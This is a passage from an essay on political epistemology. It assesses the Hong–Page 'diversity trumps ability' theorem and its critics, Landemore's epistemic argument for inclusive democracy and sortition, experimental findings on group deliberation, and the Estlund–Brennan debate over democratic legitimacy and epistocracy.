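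This answers Thompson's charge that randomness produces the result, but it also makes the claim about diversity less exciting. On this account, a group benefits from having a full set of tools, and a random draw is a fairly good way to collect one if nobody knows which tools the problem requires. Someone who knew could choose a better group.

Romaniega tries to answer both Kuehn and Singer by returning to the theorem. He proves a version without copies or probability, in which solvers who can always improve on one another's answers together outperform the best of them. He argues that this version contains everything in the original that concerns diversity and ability. The rest of Hong and Page's proof shows only that large enough random draws will include the right members, which would be equally true of balls drawn from a box.

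He then notes that the conditions also imply that a large enough random group would always find the best answer and that its members would always agree on it. No real committee is like that, which he takes as a reason to doubt the conditions. He also points out that, under the theorem's rules, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would get no further with a hard problem than one. If copies can share the work or improve on their first attempt, the theorem no longer guarantees that a random group will win.

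The original theorem depends even on its assumption that there is only one best agent. Romaniega describes two agents who tie for the highest average. One turns both poor answers into a fairly good one, and the other turns the fairly good answer into the best. Together they succeed from every starting point, so no random group can outperform them. The theorem's assumption excludes this case and guarantees that the group of top performers consists of copies of one agent, so the theorem never compares a random group with a team of different experts.

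Romaniega offers a rival theorem to Hong and Page's. He keeps their general framework but removes the copies and revises other conditions to make the comparison between ability and diversity fair, and he finds that ability then matters far more. The opposite results show how much depends on the choice of conditions. Romaniega thinks his are more realistic, but neither proof contains evidence about how real people solve problems, so neither theorem can establish whether able or diverse groups do better in practice.

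### When the best performers win

The simulation is harder to dismiss than the theorem because its random group beats nine different agents. But it is doubtful that those nine are experts. On a random ring, knowing the value of one point doesn't help predict the value of any other, so a rule that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. On one ring that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best rules included steps 4 and 12, but neither step appeared in any of the nine best rules on the next two rings they list. They suggest calling these agents the luckiest rather than the best. An expert should do well on new problems of a familiar kind. For example, someone who is good at judging the fuel consumption of one year's cars should also be good at judging the next year's.

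To allow for skill of this kind, Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring. They gave random values to only some points and joined these with straight lines, so that good answers tend to lie near other good answers. The smoothness of a ring is the average distance between the points with random values.

On smoother rings, the same steps succeed from one ring to the next. At a smoothness of 5, steps 1 and 12 each appear in more than 99% of the best rules. A step of 1 lets an agent follow any slope to the top, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of jumping across a valley to higher ground. An agent's score on one such ring therefore helps predict its score on another, as one would expect if it had a real skill.

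With steps of up to 12, random groups do better up to a smoothness of about 4, and groups of the best performers do better beyond it. The margin is again small. At a smoothness of 6, the best performers average 0.760 and the random group 0.756, out of a maximum of 1. Skill appears at a lower smoothness than the one at which the best performers start to win. At a smoothness of 1, almost all of the best rules already include the step of 1, but random groups still do better. Diversity can therefore beat agents whose skill carries over from one problem to the next, but with steps of up to 12 it does so only within a narrow range of smoothness.

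Diversity regains its advantage when agents have more steps to choose from. At a smoothness of 8, the best performers win if agents choose steps from 1 to 12, but random groups win if the range extends to 24. As a rough rule, random groups do better when the largest available step is at least three times the smoothness. With more steps available, random rules repeat one another less, while the best rules still resemble one another. Random groups also do better relative to the best performers as group size increases.

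Grim and colleagues found that the way a group works together also makes a large difference, though Hong and Page thought it made little. They replaced the relay with a "tournament", in which all the agents search from the same point at once and the highest point anyone finds becomes everyone's next starting point. With more than about ten steps available, this gives random groups a strong advantage and removes much of the best performers' lead on smoother rings.

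In a tournament, however, mixed teams of experts and non-experts often appear to do best, according to *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues. This fits the coverage explanation. The experts bring steps that work on most rings of that kind, and the other members bring unusual steps for the places where the experts get stuck. Choosing only between a team of experts and a team without them would exclude the mixed team, which is often the best option.

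Lukas Wallrich (2022), in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, replicated both studies but found the limits "less severe" than Grim and colleagues suggested. In his view, diverse groups still do better overall in this kind of model, where "overall" means across the settings that the modellers tried. Nobody knows how smooth a problem like a housing shortage or an epidemic is, or how many steps are available to the people working on it, so we can't tell from a count of settings which kind of group would more often do better outside the model.

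### Why the models cannot settle the trade-off

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, doubt that the original simulation can compare diversity with ability at all, because its ring of random values has no pattern for an able agent to exploit. They added a staircase to the ring, a series of rising values that an agent can climb only with the right steps. One staircase might require steps of 5 and 12, and a more complex one would require a longer list of steps.

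On these rings, the best performers do better when groups are small and the staircase requires few different steps, while random groups do slightly better when groups are large and the staircase requires many. In one set of runs, where the staircase required three different steps, the best performers lost their lead once groups had more than about ten members. By then the random groups were again close to having every possible step.

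Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also tested an older model by Hong and Page, which Page often uses to explain the idea to a general audience. The model represents a problem as a list of yes-or-no choices, and an agent as a few moves that each reverse certain choices. For example, someone planning a building might reverse the decisions about a lift and a flat roof together, and keep the change only if the design improves. In runs with 20 choices and random starting points, neither kind of group had a systematic advantage.

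This is weaker evidence against diversity than it seems, because the model is also flawed. Making the same move twice restores the original choices, so an agent's moves combine in very few ways. Four moves can reach at most 16 versions of a plan, although 20 choices allow more than a million. Diversity is supposed to help by leading the group into new regions of the problem, but an extra member with a new move cannot do that here. Experts can't do much in this model either, because its values are random and there is no pattern for them to use. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude that diversity may well beat ability in many cases, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does. They say that better models, and preferably experiments, are needed.

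Evidence from outside Hong and Page's model gives no simple ranking of diversity and ability. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), a simulation study that reviews earlier research, diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems. This is a difficulty for the claim that diversity beats ability, because Hong and Page proposed it for hard problems. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) used simulations and human participants to test ways of organising a group. People can build on one another's answers, as in Hong and Page's relay, or work separately and keep the best answer. The study found that the better method depends on the people's skill and the complexity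 of the problem.

### Complementary skills

These objections leave intact a more modest claim, that the best team does not always consist of the best individuals. What a person adds depends on what the others can already do. Mayo-Wilson, in *FEW Comments*, suggests that a random selection of professional basketball players would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant in 2003, when he was the best player in the league, because a team needs someone to pass the ball. Hong and Page's simulation illustrates the same point with different agents in place of clones. Romaniega's small example shows why the claim holds, since Solver 2 greatly helps a team that is stuck at b but adds nothing to a team that can already get from b to c.

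Hard problems leave the most room for such help, because the best individual could solve an easy one alone. In the model with yes-or-no choices, Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in 12% to 23% of cases, depending on group size, a new member improved the group's answer by more than the previous new member had. A late arrival can therefore supply something the group lacked. On average, though, each new member contributed less than the last, so adding people simply because they are different may help less than adding someone more able.

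Diverse groups also need some agreement about what counts as an improvement. In Hong and Page's model, all agents can see which of two points is higher, and they agree about it. If two agents ranked the points in opposite orders, each could undo the other's moves and the relay might never end. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* examines scientists who judge by different standards, and suggests that they do best by telling one another about everything they find. An approach that seems worthless to the scientist who discovers it may be what a colleague needs. In that model, however, scientists can succeed without all arriving at the same answer.

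The comparison is also narrower than the word "random" suggests. The nine random agents come from the same 1,320 rules as the nine best, use just as many steps, and recognise a better answer just as reliably. In his slides, Page makes it a condition that all the problem solvers be "smart". His result compares two ways of choosing from a pool of capable solvers. It gives no reason to expect help from people who cannot tell a better answer from a worse one, or who cannot improve on any answer the others reach.

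## From diversity to democracy: Landemore's argument for including everyone

Hélène Landemore extends Hong and Page's result to whole societies. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a democratic procedure is likely to make better decisions than any undemocratic one, "such as a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". As *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) points out, her argument rests heavily on Hong and Page's work. Her conclusion is much stronger than Estlund's, who argues only that democracy is more likely than a coin toss to find the right answer.

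The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can foresee which problems a society will face over the coming years.
2. So nobody can say in advance whose way of thinking those problems will require.
3. When a group searches for solutions, cognitive diversity matters more than average ability, provided that all the members are reasonably capable. When it votes, diversity matters as much as ability.
4. Including more people on equal terms is the cheapest and simplest way to secure this diversity.
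5. So inclusive deliberation followed by majority rule will, over many problems, produce better decisions than rule by any smaller group chosen in advance.

### Why unpredictability matters

Landemore favors including everyone over choosing a varied team of experts because politics is unpredictable. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2012), she accepts that if we knew an economic crisis was coming, an assembly of people who understood economics and belonged to rival schools would presumably do better. But wars and financial crises arrive without much warning, and an assembly chosen for one problem may be poorly equipped for the next. A body full of economists and environmentalists, for example, might include nobody who understands the difficulties of poor single mothers.

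Ability can still matter when problems are unpredictable. Hospitals keep doctors on duty without knowing which patients will arrive, because medical training helps with most of them. Rule by a few would have a similar advantage if some general skill, such as weighing evidence well, helped with most political problems. Landemore doubts that political experts have much of an advantage, and cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that their predictions are hardly better than lay people's. Romaniega draws the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty about future problems, arguing that it would be prudent to choose people competent enough to handle whatever comes.

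Landemore answered, in a 2021 debate with the philosopher Jason Brennan, that an epistocracy would sooner or later face an issue on which it needed the people it had excluded. Even if this was unlikely, the harm might be huge. The rulers could consult those people when the issue arose, but only if they realised they were missing something.

Landemore's main example of problem solving comes from Wooster Square, a neighbourhood of New Haven, Connecticut, where residents wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. The police parked a car nearby, but the muggings resumed whenever it left. Someone suggested lighting the bridge. A technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights difficult, so another participant asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said they were too expensive, and someone else suggested applying for federal stimulus money. The city installed three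 lamps, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

Landemore takes this as a case in which non-experts did better than the experts, meaning the police. But the technician and the accountant were experts too, and they ruled out plans that would have failed. Like many of the simulations, the example supports a mixed group rather than one without experts. It is also a single case that she selected, and it turned out well.

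### Diversity at the ballot box

Deliberation produces proposals, and a majority vote then chooses between them. Landemore treats voting as a kind of prediction, in which each citizen judges which option would turn out best. For this stage she uses another of Page's results, the diversity prediction theorem, which applies when people estimate a quantity and the group takes their average:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

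The collective error is the squared distance between the group's average guess and the truth. The average individual error is the mean squared distance between each guess and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose a bridge will cost 100 million dollars and two people guess 90 million and 110 million. Measured in millions, each guess has a squared error of 100, the diversity is also 100, and the collective error is 0 because the average guess is correct.

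Landemore inferred that one more unit of diversity reduces the collective error by as much as one more unit of ability. Romaniega points out that this is a mistake because a change in the guesses usually changes both the diversity and the average individual error. If the second person guesses 130 instead of 110, diversity rises from 100 to 400, but the average individual error rises from 100 to 500, so the collective error rises from 0 to 100. The equation is always true, but it gives no reason to expect a more diverse electorate to be more accurate unless its members' guesses are also reasonably good.

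Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, adds that voters who look at different things tend to make different mistakes. One person may judge presidential candidates by their competence on social issues and another by their competence on economic issues, so where the first is wrong, the second is more likely to be right. Even three voters can therefore be more accurate together than alone. She concedes that this effect is limited because voters consider a limited number of aspects of a candidate. In a large electorate, many people will rely on the same aspects, and their errors will coincide unless they combine those aspects in different ways.

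### From diversity to numbers

Hong and Page's theorem concerns diversity rather than size. Landemore connects the two through what she calls the "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem". She reasons that if twelve people think more diversely than one, then 43 will think more diversely than twelve, and 123 or 500 more diversely still. Since diversity can make up for lower ability, the larger group is likely to be smarter even if the newcomers lower its average ability, at least up to a point.

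Despite its name, this is a plausible conjecture, not a theorem. Landemore admits that diversity will not always increase with numbers, but she thinks it more plausible that larger groups are more diverse than that smaller ones are. Her critics do not need to assume that smaller groups are more diverse, because they can grant that every newcomer adds some diversity and still argue that the gain soon becomes too small to make up for the loss of ability.

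How soon this happens depends on how rare the missing perspective is. In Hong and Page's simulation, nine random agents have about eleven of the twelve possible steps between them, and doubling the group adds less than one more on average. But if only one citizen in 500 has the experience that a problem requires, a random group of 12 has about a 2% chance of including such a person, a group of 150 about 26%, and a group of 500 about 63%. Large groups are therefore valuable mainly when few people have the needed perspective.

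The newcomers must also think differently, not just come from different backgrounds, though Landemore expects the two to be correlated. She thinks cognitive diversity occurs naturally because people have different talents and experiences. For example, people from Chicago tend to overestimate the population of Milwaukee, while people from smaller cities tend to underestimate it, because both base their estimates on the city they know.

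However, people with different backgrounds may still have learned the same mistake. Landemore accepts that if citizens share a prejudice or a false belief about economics, majority rule will amplify it and may produce a worse decision than one random citizen would. She thinks this unlikely where voters are minimally sophisticated and society encourages dissent. Her reply is reasonable for familiar subjects but less convincing for a subject that few people have studied, because citizens who disagree about almost everything else may all have picked up the same wrong idea about it.

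### The limits of conversation

Landemore accepts that deliberation becomes chaotic beyond a certain size, and concludes that a smaller body must represent everyone else. She prefers choosing its members by lottery (sortition) to electing them, because people who run for office tend to have similar personalities and elections favour the rich and the educated. Random selection would not raise the members' average ability, but it would reproduce the public's diversity on a smaller scale. She thinks quotas would do this less well because nobody knows in advance which categories matter.

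Choosing representatives by lottery might someday put dangerous people in charge. Landemore imagines a country where a quarter of the population are white supremacists and a lottery picks 50 representatives every four years. The white supremacists would win a majority in only 0.0038% of draws, and it would take almost 73,000 years for the chance of at least one such majority to reach 50%. But a lottery offers no such protection against errors that most people share. If 60% of citizens hold the same false belief, they will form a majority in about 90% of assemblies of this size before deliberation begins.

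Even an assembly is too large for everyone to talk to everyone. Deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens discuss an issue, may involve 500 people, but much of the discussion happens in groups of about 15. If one citizen in 50 has the relevant experience, an assembly of 500 will almost certainly include several such people, but a given group of 15 has only about a 26% chance of including one. The assembly as a whole benefits only if what these people know reaches the other groups.

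### Recognising a better proposal

Landemore illustrates deliberation with three members of the French parliament who must choose a city for the trial of a new programme. Each suggestion prompts a better one until they reach the best. On a scale of 0 to 10, Marseille is worth 7, Paris 8, Grenoble 9 and Caen 10. The first member proposes Marseille because it is large, and the second says Paris would be better. The third objects that Paris is expensive and suggests Grenoble, which reminds the first that Caen is about the same size and less polluted.

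This works because all three members immediately see which of two cities is better. Landemore calls this the assumption of an "oracle", a machine, person or intuition from which the group learns how good any proposal is. But a government usually runs a trial because it does not know how well a programme will work. If the members had wrongly ranked Paris above Grenoble, more suggestions would not have helped.

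Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, argues that this assumption leads Landemore to underestimate the complexity of political problems. A pension reform, for example, depends on how employers, savers and later governments respond, and its results may take decades to appear. The wider and slower a policy's effects, the harder it is to tell which proposal is best, and the less a group gains from having more proposals.

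Benson offers a different model without an oracle, in which each type of thinking has diminishing returns, so someone who thinks like the existing members adds less than someone who thinks differently. Benson concludes that groups selected by lot would benefit more from diversity than elected bodies or epistocracies would, even on complex problems. This supports sortition, but diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative, so the argument does not support Landemore's claim that democracy would probably outperform any council of experts.

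*Landemore: Open Democracy, part 4* (2021), from a critical series on the blog Equality by Lot, objects that Landemore also takes agreement on problems and goals for granted. She does say that the residents of Wooster Square all wanted a safer neighbourhood, and that conflicting goals would have harmed their search.

Landemore replies that discussion can sometimes turn a conflict into a shared problem. Suppose one person in a library wants a window open for fresh air, and another wants it shut because of the draught. If they ask how to make the room comfortable for both, they may decide to open a window in the next room. Landemore accepts that many political conflicts have no such solution. Including more people also tends to bring in more goals along with more ways of thinking. Her argument holds differences in goals constant, which no real assembly can do.

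### Whether the theorem applies to politics

Landemore names four conditions for Hong and Page's theorem: the problem is hard, everyone is fairly smart, people think differently enough to get stuck in different places, and both the group and the pool it comes from are large. She says these are not "utterly demanding". Romaniega replies that she has left out several of the theorem's most restrictive conditions, including that copies of a person achieve no more together than one does alone.

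He also argues that she misreads the condition about being smart, which she took from Page's book. Formally, the condition requires only that one could list the points where each person gets stuck. Someone who always turned a proposal into the worst possible one would meet it. The original theorem excludes such people through a separate, much stronger condition, that nobody ever replaces an answer with a worse one. Voters can easily be what Landemore calls "not too dumb" without meeting that standard.

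*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) proves that decisions between only two options also cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires that someone be able to move from the worse option to the better one. But a person who can do that and never abandons the better option reaches the best answer from every starting point, which the theorem assumes nobody can do. Landemore could reply that deliberation should generate many options before the vote, but real assemblies often begin with just two.

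Landemore also says that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, which is one reason to vote afterwards. Romaniega sees a contradiction here, because the theorem's conditions imply unanimity. In a 2014 reply to another critic, Landemore insisted that she did not need to assume disagreement away. Her view of democracy is sensible, but it requires her to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

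Her more general defence is that the argument describes an ideal. She called it "purely a priori" in 2012 and later said that it could serve as a benchmark for judging existing democracies even if it did not explain how they work. An ideal is useful as a benchmark only if moving towards it improves decisions, and Hong and Page's theorem does not guarantee this when a group meets only some of the theorem's conditions. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real groups make better decisions by deliberating.

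### How accurate deliberating groups are

Landemore's own evidence comes mainly from deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts for at most two days, and then survey them again. She reports that participants' preferences became better informed on subjects including energy policy and pensions. She also cites the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly of 2004, which produced a sophisticated proposal for electoral reform after several months' work.

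This shows that ordinary people can learn about complicated subjects, but not that learning more leads them to better decisions. Defending the public against the charge of ignorance, Landemore argues that factual quizzes test what journalists and policy analysts need to know, and that nobody has shown that people who fail them make worse political choices. If she is right, higher scores after deliberation are weak evidence that people would now make better choices. Deliberative polls also do little to test whether citizens can invent solutions, because the organisers set the options beforehand, as *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) notes.

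Researchers can measure accuracy directly when they ask questions with known answers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on joint answers. Averaging the joint answers of four groups, or twenty people, gave a more accurate result than averaging the original answers of thousands of individuals.

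The separation between groups probably mattered, because members could correct one another's wild guesses without a mistake in one group spreading to the others. The result supports discussion, but also suggests that several small groups working independently may do better than one large assembly. It is less clear that the result applies to policy, because people choosing between different laws cannot average their answers.

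Merely learning what others think can make a crowd's judgement worse. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people to answer factual questions five times each. When participants saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but their collective error did not fall. Unlike the groups of five, they saw only numbers and could not exchange reasons.

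Discussion often fails when each person knows something the others don't. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. In some groups, every member received all the facts. In others, the facts that favoured the best candidate were scattered among the members, so each had reason to prefer someone else. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The students could have found the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but they talked mostly about what they all already knew.

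Li Lu and colleagues (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. Landemore blames many failures of deliberation on like-minded groups that never seriously argue. Members of hidden-profile groups often start out agreeing too, but they fail to use the diverse information they hold between them, which includes every fact they need to discover their mistake.

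### When discussion overturns a correct majority

Landemore also illustrates her argument with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter persuades a jury to reconsider a mistaken verdict. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model how a dissenter can instead persuade a correct majority to make the wrong choice. In their smallest example, five pieces of evidence support option A and four support option B, so A is the better choice. Three people know three pieces each, and A leads by two votes to one. The dissenter then reveals two pieces of evidence for B that the others have not seen, and all three vote for B.

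In the general model, each person finds the same number of pieces of evidence at random and supports whichever option they found more evidence for. After a vote, everyone who disagrees with the majority reveals all their evidence for their own side. Everyone takes it into account and votes again, and this repeats until nobody has anything new to reveal.

Suppose there are 60 pieces of evidence for A and 40 for B, and each person finds 39 of them. A large group will almost certainly start with a majority for A, as in Condorcet's theorem. But it will also contain many supporters of B, who between them almost certainly know all 40 pieces in its favour. Once they have revealed these, everyone knows 40 pieces for B and at most 39 for A, so everyone supports B. With no disagreement left, the discussion ends, and most of the evidence for A may never come out.

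The outcome depends on how much people know beforehand:

| Pieces each person finds, out of 100 | What a large group does |
|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Starts with A and ends with B |
| 41 to 63 | Starts with A, switches to B, then returns to A |
| 69 or more | Stays with A |

In the middle range, a few people know enough to keep supporting A. They are now the dissenters, so they reveal the evidence for A and win the others back. Bauer and Haret suspect that the lowest range may be the most realistic, because the other ranges require people to study a lot of evidence before forming an opinion.

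Adding people makes the failure in the lowest range more certain, since a larger minority is more likely to know all the evidence for B. This happens because only dissenters speak. If the majority also had to give its reasons, a large group would almost certainly hear all 100 pieces and choose A. The simulations support this explanation. When people found relatively little evidence, groups did much better if the evidence for A was somewhat harder to find than the evidence for B, because A was then usually behind in the first vote and its supporters were the ones who spoke.

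People in the model never lie or reject evidence, and they give every piece equal weight, so we cannot use it to estimate how often real groups go wrong in this way. But it does count against Landemore's claim, in her debate with Brennan, that there is no reason to exclude anyone from deliberation because one more uninformed voice can at most delay a good conclusion. In the model, people who reveal only genuine evidence can permanently lead a group away from the right answer. Excluding the dissenters would still be a poor remedy, because in other cases they are right.

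### Open democracy

*Open Democracy* (2020) turns Landemore's argument into a design for government. In this model, ordinary citizens, often chosen by lottery, set the agenda and make the laws in place of elected politicians. Its five institutional principles are participation rights, which let citizens propose laws as well as vote on them; deliberation; majority rule; representation open to everyone on equal terms; and transparency.

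The central institution is the "open mini-public", a randomly selected assembly of about 150 to 1,000 people who meet for a few days to a few years. It would set the agenda and make laws, while other citizens contributed through online platforms and local forums. Membership would rotate. Landemore had argued in 2012 that representatives who stay in power too long begin to think alike, however they were chosen.

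Besides improving decisions, sortition is meant to make access to power more equal. Elections give people an equal vote, but most people have almost no chance of winning office, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance. Even if the argument from diversity failed, this would still be a reason to think sortition is fairer, though not that it produces better laws.

One objection is that an increasingly complex world needs more specialisation, not amateurs in charge. According to *Landemore: Open Democracy, part 10* (2021), from the same critical series, Landemore replies that experts should advise the citizens, and that diversity gives the group competence that its individual members lack. The post criticises her for spending only a paragraph on the role of experts. This is a gap, because citizens who rely on advisers need some way to tell whom to trust when the advisers disagree.

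*Politics Without Politicians* (2026) presents the case to general readers and takes it further, arguing that ordinary citizens chosen by lot should replace professional politicians. Landemore draws on recent French citizens' conventions, including one on the end of life that she helped to oversee. These conventions can show whether strangers can work together and draft serious proposals, but showing that they govern better than politicians would require comparing their decisions with a parliament's decisions on the same questions. She has since applied the idea to AI, and in October 2026 she discussed global public deliberation about AI on the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

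### Many problems rather than one

Landemore concludes that, over a long series of problems that nobody can predict, the group as a whole will generally know better "across the board", though different experts might know best on different issues.

Suppose a country will face five kinds of problem equally often. A fixed panel of experts makes the right decision 90% of the time on one kind and 60% of the time on the other four, for an average of 66%. A citizens' assembly that is right 70% of the time on every kind does better overall, even though the panel is far better on its own subject. But if the country could find a suitable panel for each problem as it arose, it would be right 90% of the time.

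Landemore considers a version of this last possibility, in which a different assembly meets for each issue. She calls it an interesting solution but sets it aside because she wants to keep a central legislature. Her argument therefore supports sortition for a general-purpose parliament more directly than for an assembly that meets to answer one question. Once people know the question, they can look for those who understand it best, and her argument from unpredictability no longer rules out choosing them. A country deciding how fast to develop AI already knows that question, though it can't foresee all the others AI will raise.

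## Legitimacy: whether being right gives a right to decide

Even if a country could identify the people who best understand how fast AI should advance, it would still have to decide whether their knowledge gave them the right to set the pace for everyone else. According to step 4 of the shared-goals argument, accuracy together with inclusion makes a decision legitimate. David Estlund defends a similar view in *Democratic Authority*, though he requires only modest accuracy.

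### Experts and bosses

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy", and his reply to a would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. So the fact that nobody would treat a dying patient by holding a vote doesn't show that experts should rule.

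Estlund gives religion as an example. Suppose one religion is true and you follow another. If knowledge gave people a right to rule, followers of the true religion could rule over you, even though you sincerely doubt that they know anything you don't. Estlund thinks your doubt blocks their claim even though you are mistaken. He therefore holds that nobody may have power over others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view.

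Some objections do not count. A man who thinks that his race should rule the others will reject political equality, but nobody owes him a justification he would accept. Other views qualify even though they are false, so a government could not legitimately force atheists to follow Catholic doctrine even if the pope knew God's will. Estlund does not say exactly which views qualify. If doubting the experts' account of AI disqualified someone, a panel of those experts would easily pass the test, because the doubters' objections would not count.

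Fairness alone does not favour democracy over a coin toss, which is also fair and much cheaper than an election. But hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss. Estlund infers that people want votes to count partly because they expect voters to make more intelligent decisions than chance would produce. On his account, a democratic decision binds people if the procedure does better than chance and is the most accurate one acceptable to all qualified points of view.

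Suppose that a coin is right 50% of the time, a public vote 60% and a panel of experts 80%, but that some qualified people dispute who belongs on the panel. Estlund would say that the vote binds people but the panel's decision doesn't, even though the vote produces 20 more mistakes in every hundred decisions.

### Why a wrong verdict can bind

Estlund's model is the criminal jury. After a proper trial, a jailer must not release a convict he believes innocent, and neighbours must not punish an acquitted man they believe guilty. These duties hold even when the jury is wrong. But if juries reached their verdicts at random, it is hard to see why a jailer or a vigilante should respect them. A verdict binds people because trials tend to get the answer right, and they still have that tendency when a particular trial gets it wrong.

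Estlund calls the same view of democracy epistemic proceduralism. Suppose a legislature hears a citizen's objections to a tax, answers them badly, and charges her more than is just. On this view, she still has to pay, as long as she can live decently on what remains. Estlund says there must be limits to how unjust a binding law can be, but he doesn't try to specify them.

In Estlund's view, an outvoted citizen has to comply with the decision but does not have to agree with it. This answers part of Ingham's objection that if democracy finds correct answers, people who lose a vote should change their minds.

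Estlund argues that a useful procedure can bind people who never agreed to it, because refusing to agree can itself be wrong. Suppose a friend who has often helped you needs you to clean his garage under his direction. You would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks you can't escape the duty by wrongly refusing. Similarly, a world without public courts would be a humanitarian disaster, so people would be wrong to reject the authority of a decent jury system if offered the choice. He argues that the same is true of a decent democracy. This duty to obey doesn't permit force, since your friend may not drag you to the garage. The state may enforce its laws only if qualified people could accept the procedure.

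The weakest part of the theory is the claim that democracy beats chance. Estlund bases it on discussion rather than the jury theorem, because shared prejudices can make voters less accurate than a coin flip. He argues that people in an ideal debate would tend to reach just decisions, and that real politics can sometimes reach similar results by correcting for distortions such as the influence of wealth. This explains how a democracy could do better than chance, but it is not evidence that any democracy does. Estlund replies that a moral standard can be correct even if people never meet it, just as lying is wrong however many people lie. But even if the standard is correct, a government that fails to meet it still lacks authority.

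### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan uses juries to argue for the opposite conclusion. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that reasons from conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that none of their verdicts binds the defendant, even if it happens to be correct. Brennan concludes that when others force a high-stakes decision on people, those people have a right to have it made competently by competent decision-makers. He thinks elections regularly violate this right. *Against Democracy* (2016) likewise compares a citizen's right to competent government with a defendant's right to a fair trial.

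Brennan and Estlund agree that whether a decision is binding depends on how people reached it, not on whether it is correct. They disagree about how good the method has to be, and the jury example supports Brennan's stricter standard. Few people would accept a prison sentence from a jury that was right 55% of the time, even though that is better than a coin toss. But a court without a competent jury can release the defendant or order a new trial. A country can't avoid having a policy on AI, because doing nothing is also a policy. It may therefore have to accept the best procedure available, even if that procedure wouldn't be good enough for a criminal trial.

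Brennan also avoids the expert/boss fallacy. He would withhold power from incompetent voters, perhaps through an exam on basic social science and the candidates, rather than give it to experts. For the sake of argument, he grants that reasonable people could object to any such exam. For instance, a woman who knows nothing about the candidates might vote well by following her well-informed sister, and no exam could easily detect this.

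But voting ages have the same fault, since they exclude some seventeen-year-olds who are more competent than many adults. Brennan considers this a minor injustice. He thinks an exam would be about as unjust, and that rule by incompetent voters is worse. The comparison is imperfect because everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, while an exam could exclude the same adult for life. Brennan says, though, that almost anyone willing to study could qualify.

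Brennan's principle also applies to each voter individually, although the risk he wants to prevent depends on the electorate as a whole. Condorcet's theorem describes how barely competent individuals can form a reliable majority. Brennan replies that models of this kind do not fit real democracies. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that even if they did, defenders of epistocracy could apply the theorem to an electorate of experts only.

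### Choosing the experts

Estlund agrees that giving the right issues to the right experts would improve decisions, but he doubts that anyone can identify those experts and justify the choice to the public. For example, AI specialists disagree about how dangerous advanced systems will be, so whoever appoints a panel of them partly decides its conclusion by choosing its members.

The chosen experts may also be biased. Estlund's demographic objection is that the people who pass a test of knowledge may share hidden prejudices that outweigh what they know. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise this with an example from medicine. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them can have a higher average risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. Similarly, knowledge may improve anyone's judgement, yet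 the people who acquire it may still be worse judges on average than the people who don't.

Suppose that political knowledge raises anyone's chance of voting correctly on rent controls by 10 percentage points. If the people who acquire it mostly come from affluent circles whose attitudes lower that chance by 15 points, people who pass an exam in political knowledge will vote correctly less often than those who fail. An exam on frontier AI would raise a similar worry, since many who passed would work for AI companies and might profit from faster development.

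Ingham and Wiens argue that nobody has good reason to expect better decisions from an epistocracy than from universal suffrage, because nobody can directly measure who votes correctly. They do not claim that universal suffrage produces better decisions. Their objection has less force against experts with a long record of forecasts that can now be checked. But a good record of predicting next year's events is weak evidence of good judgement about how much risk society should accept.

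The remaining objection concerns equal standing. In a democracy the majority rules the minority on each issue, but its members don't claim to be wiser people. Estlund thinks that an epistocracy adds an "invidious comparison" between those who are fit to rule and those who are not. Brennan concedes in a 2016 post on the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that restricting the vote communicates that some citizens have better political judgement. Anyone who thinks that this message is true and that the gain in accuracy is large may still consider the restriction justified.

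Landa and Pevnick (2019) reject the choice between democracy and epistocracy, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of rule by the competent. They think it also avoids the objections to epistocracy about bias and disagreement. If they are right, a country can have competent rulers and still give every citizen an equal vote.

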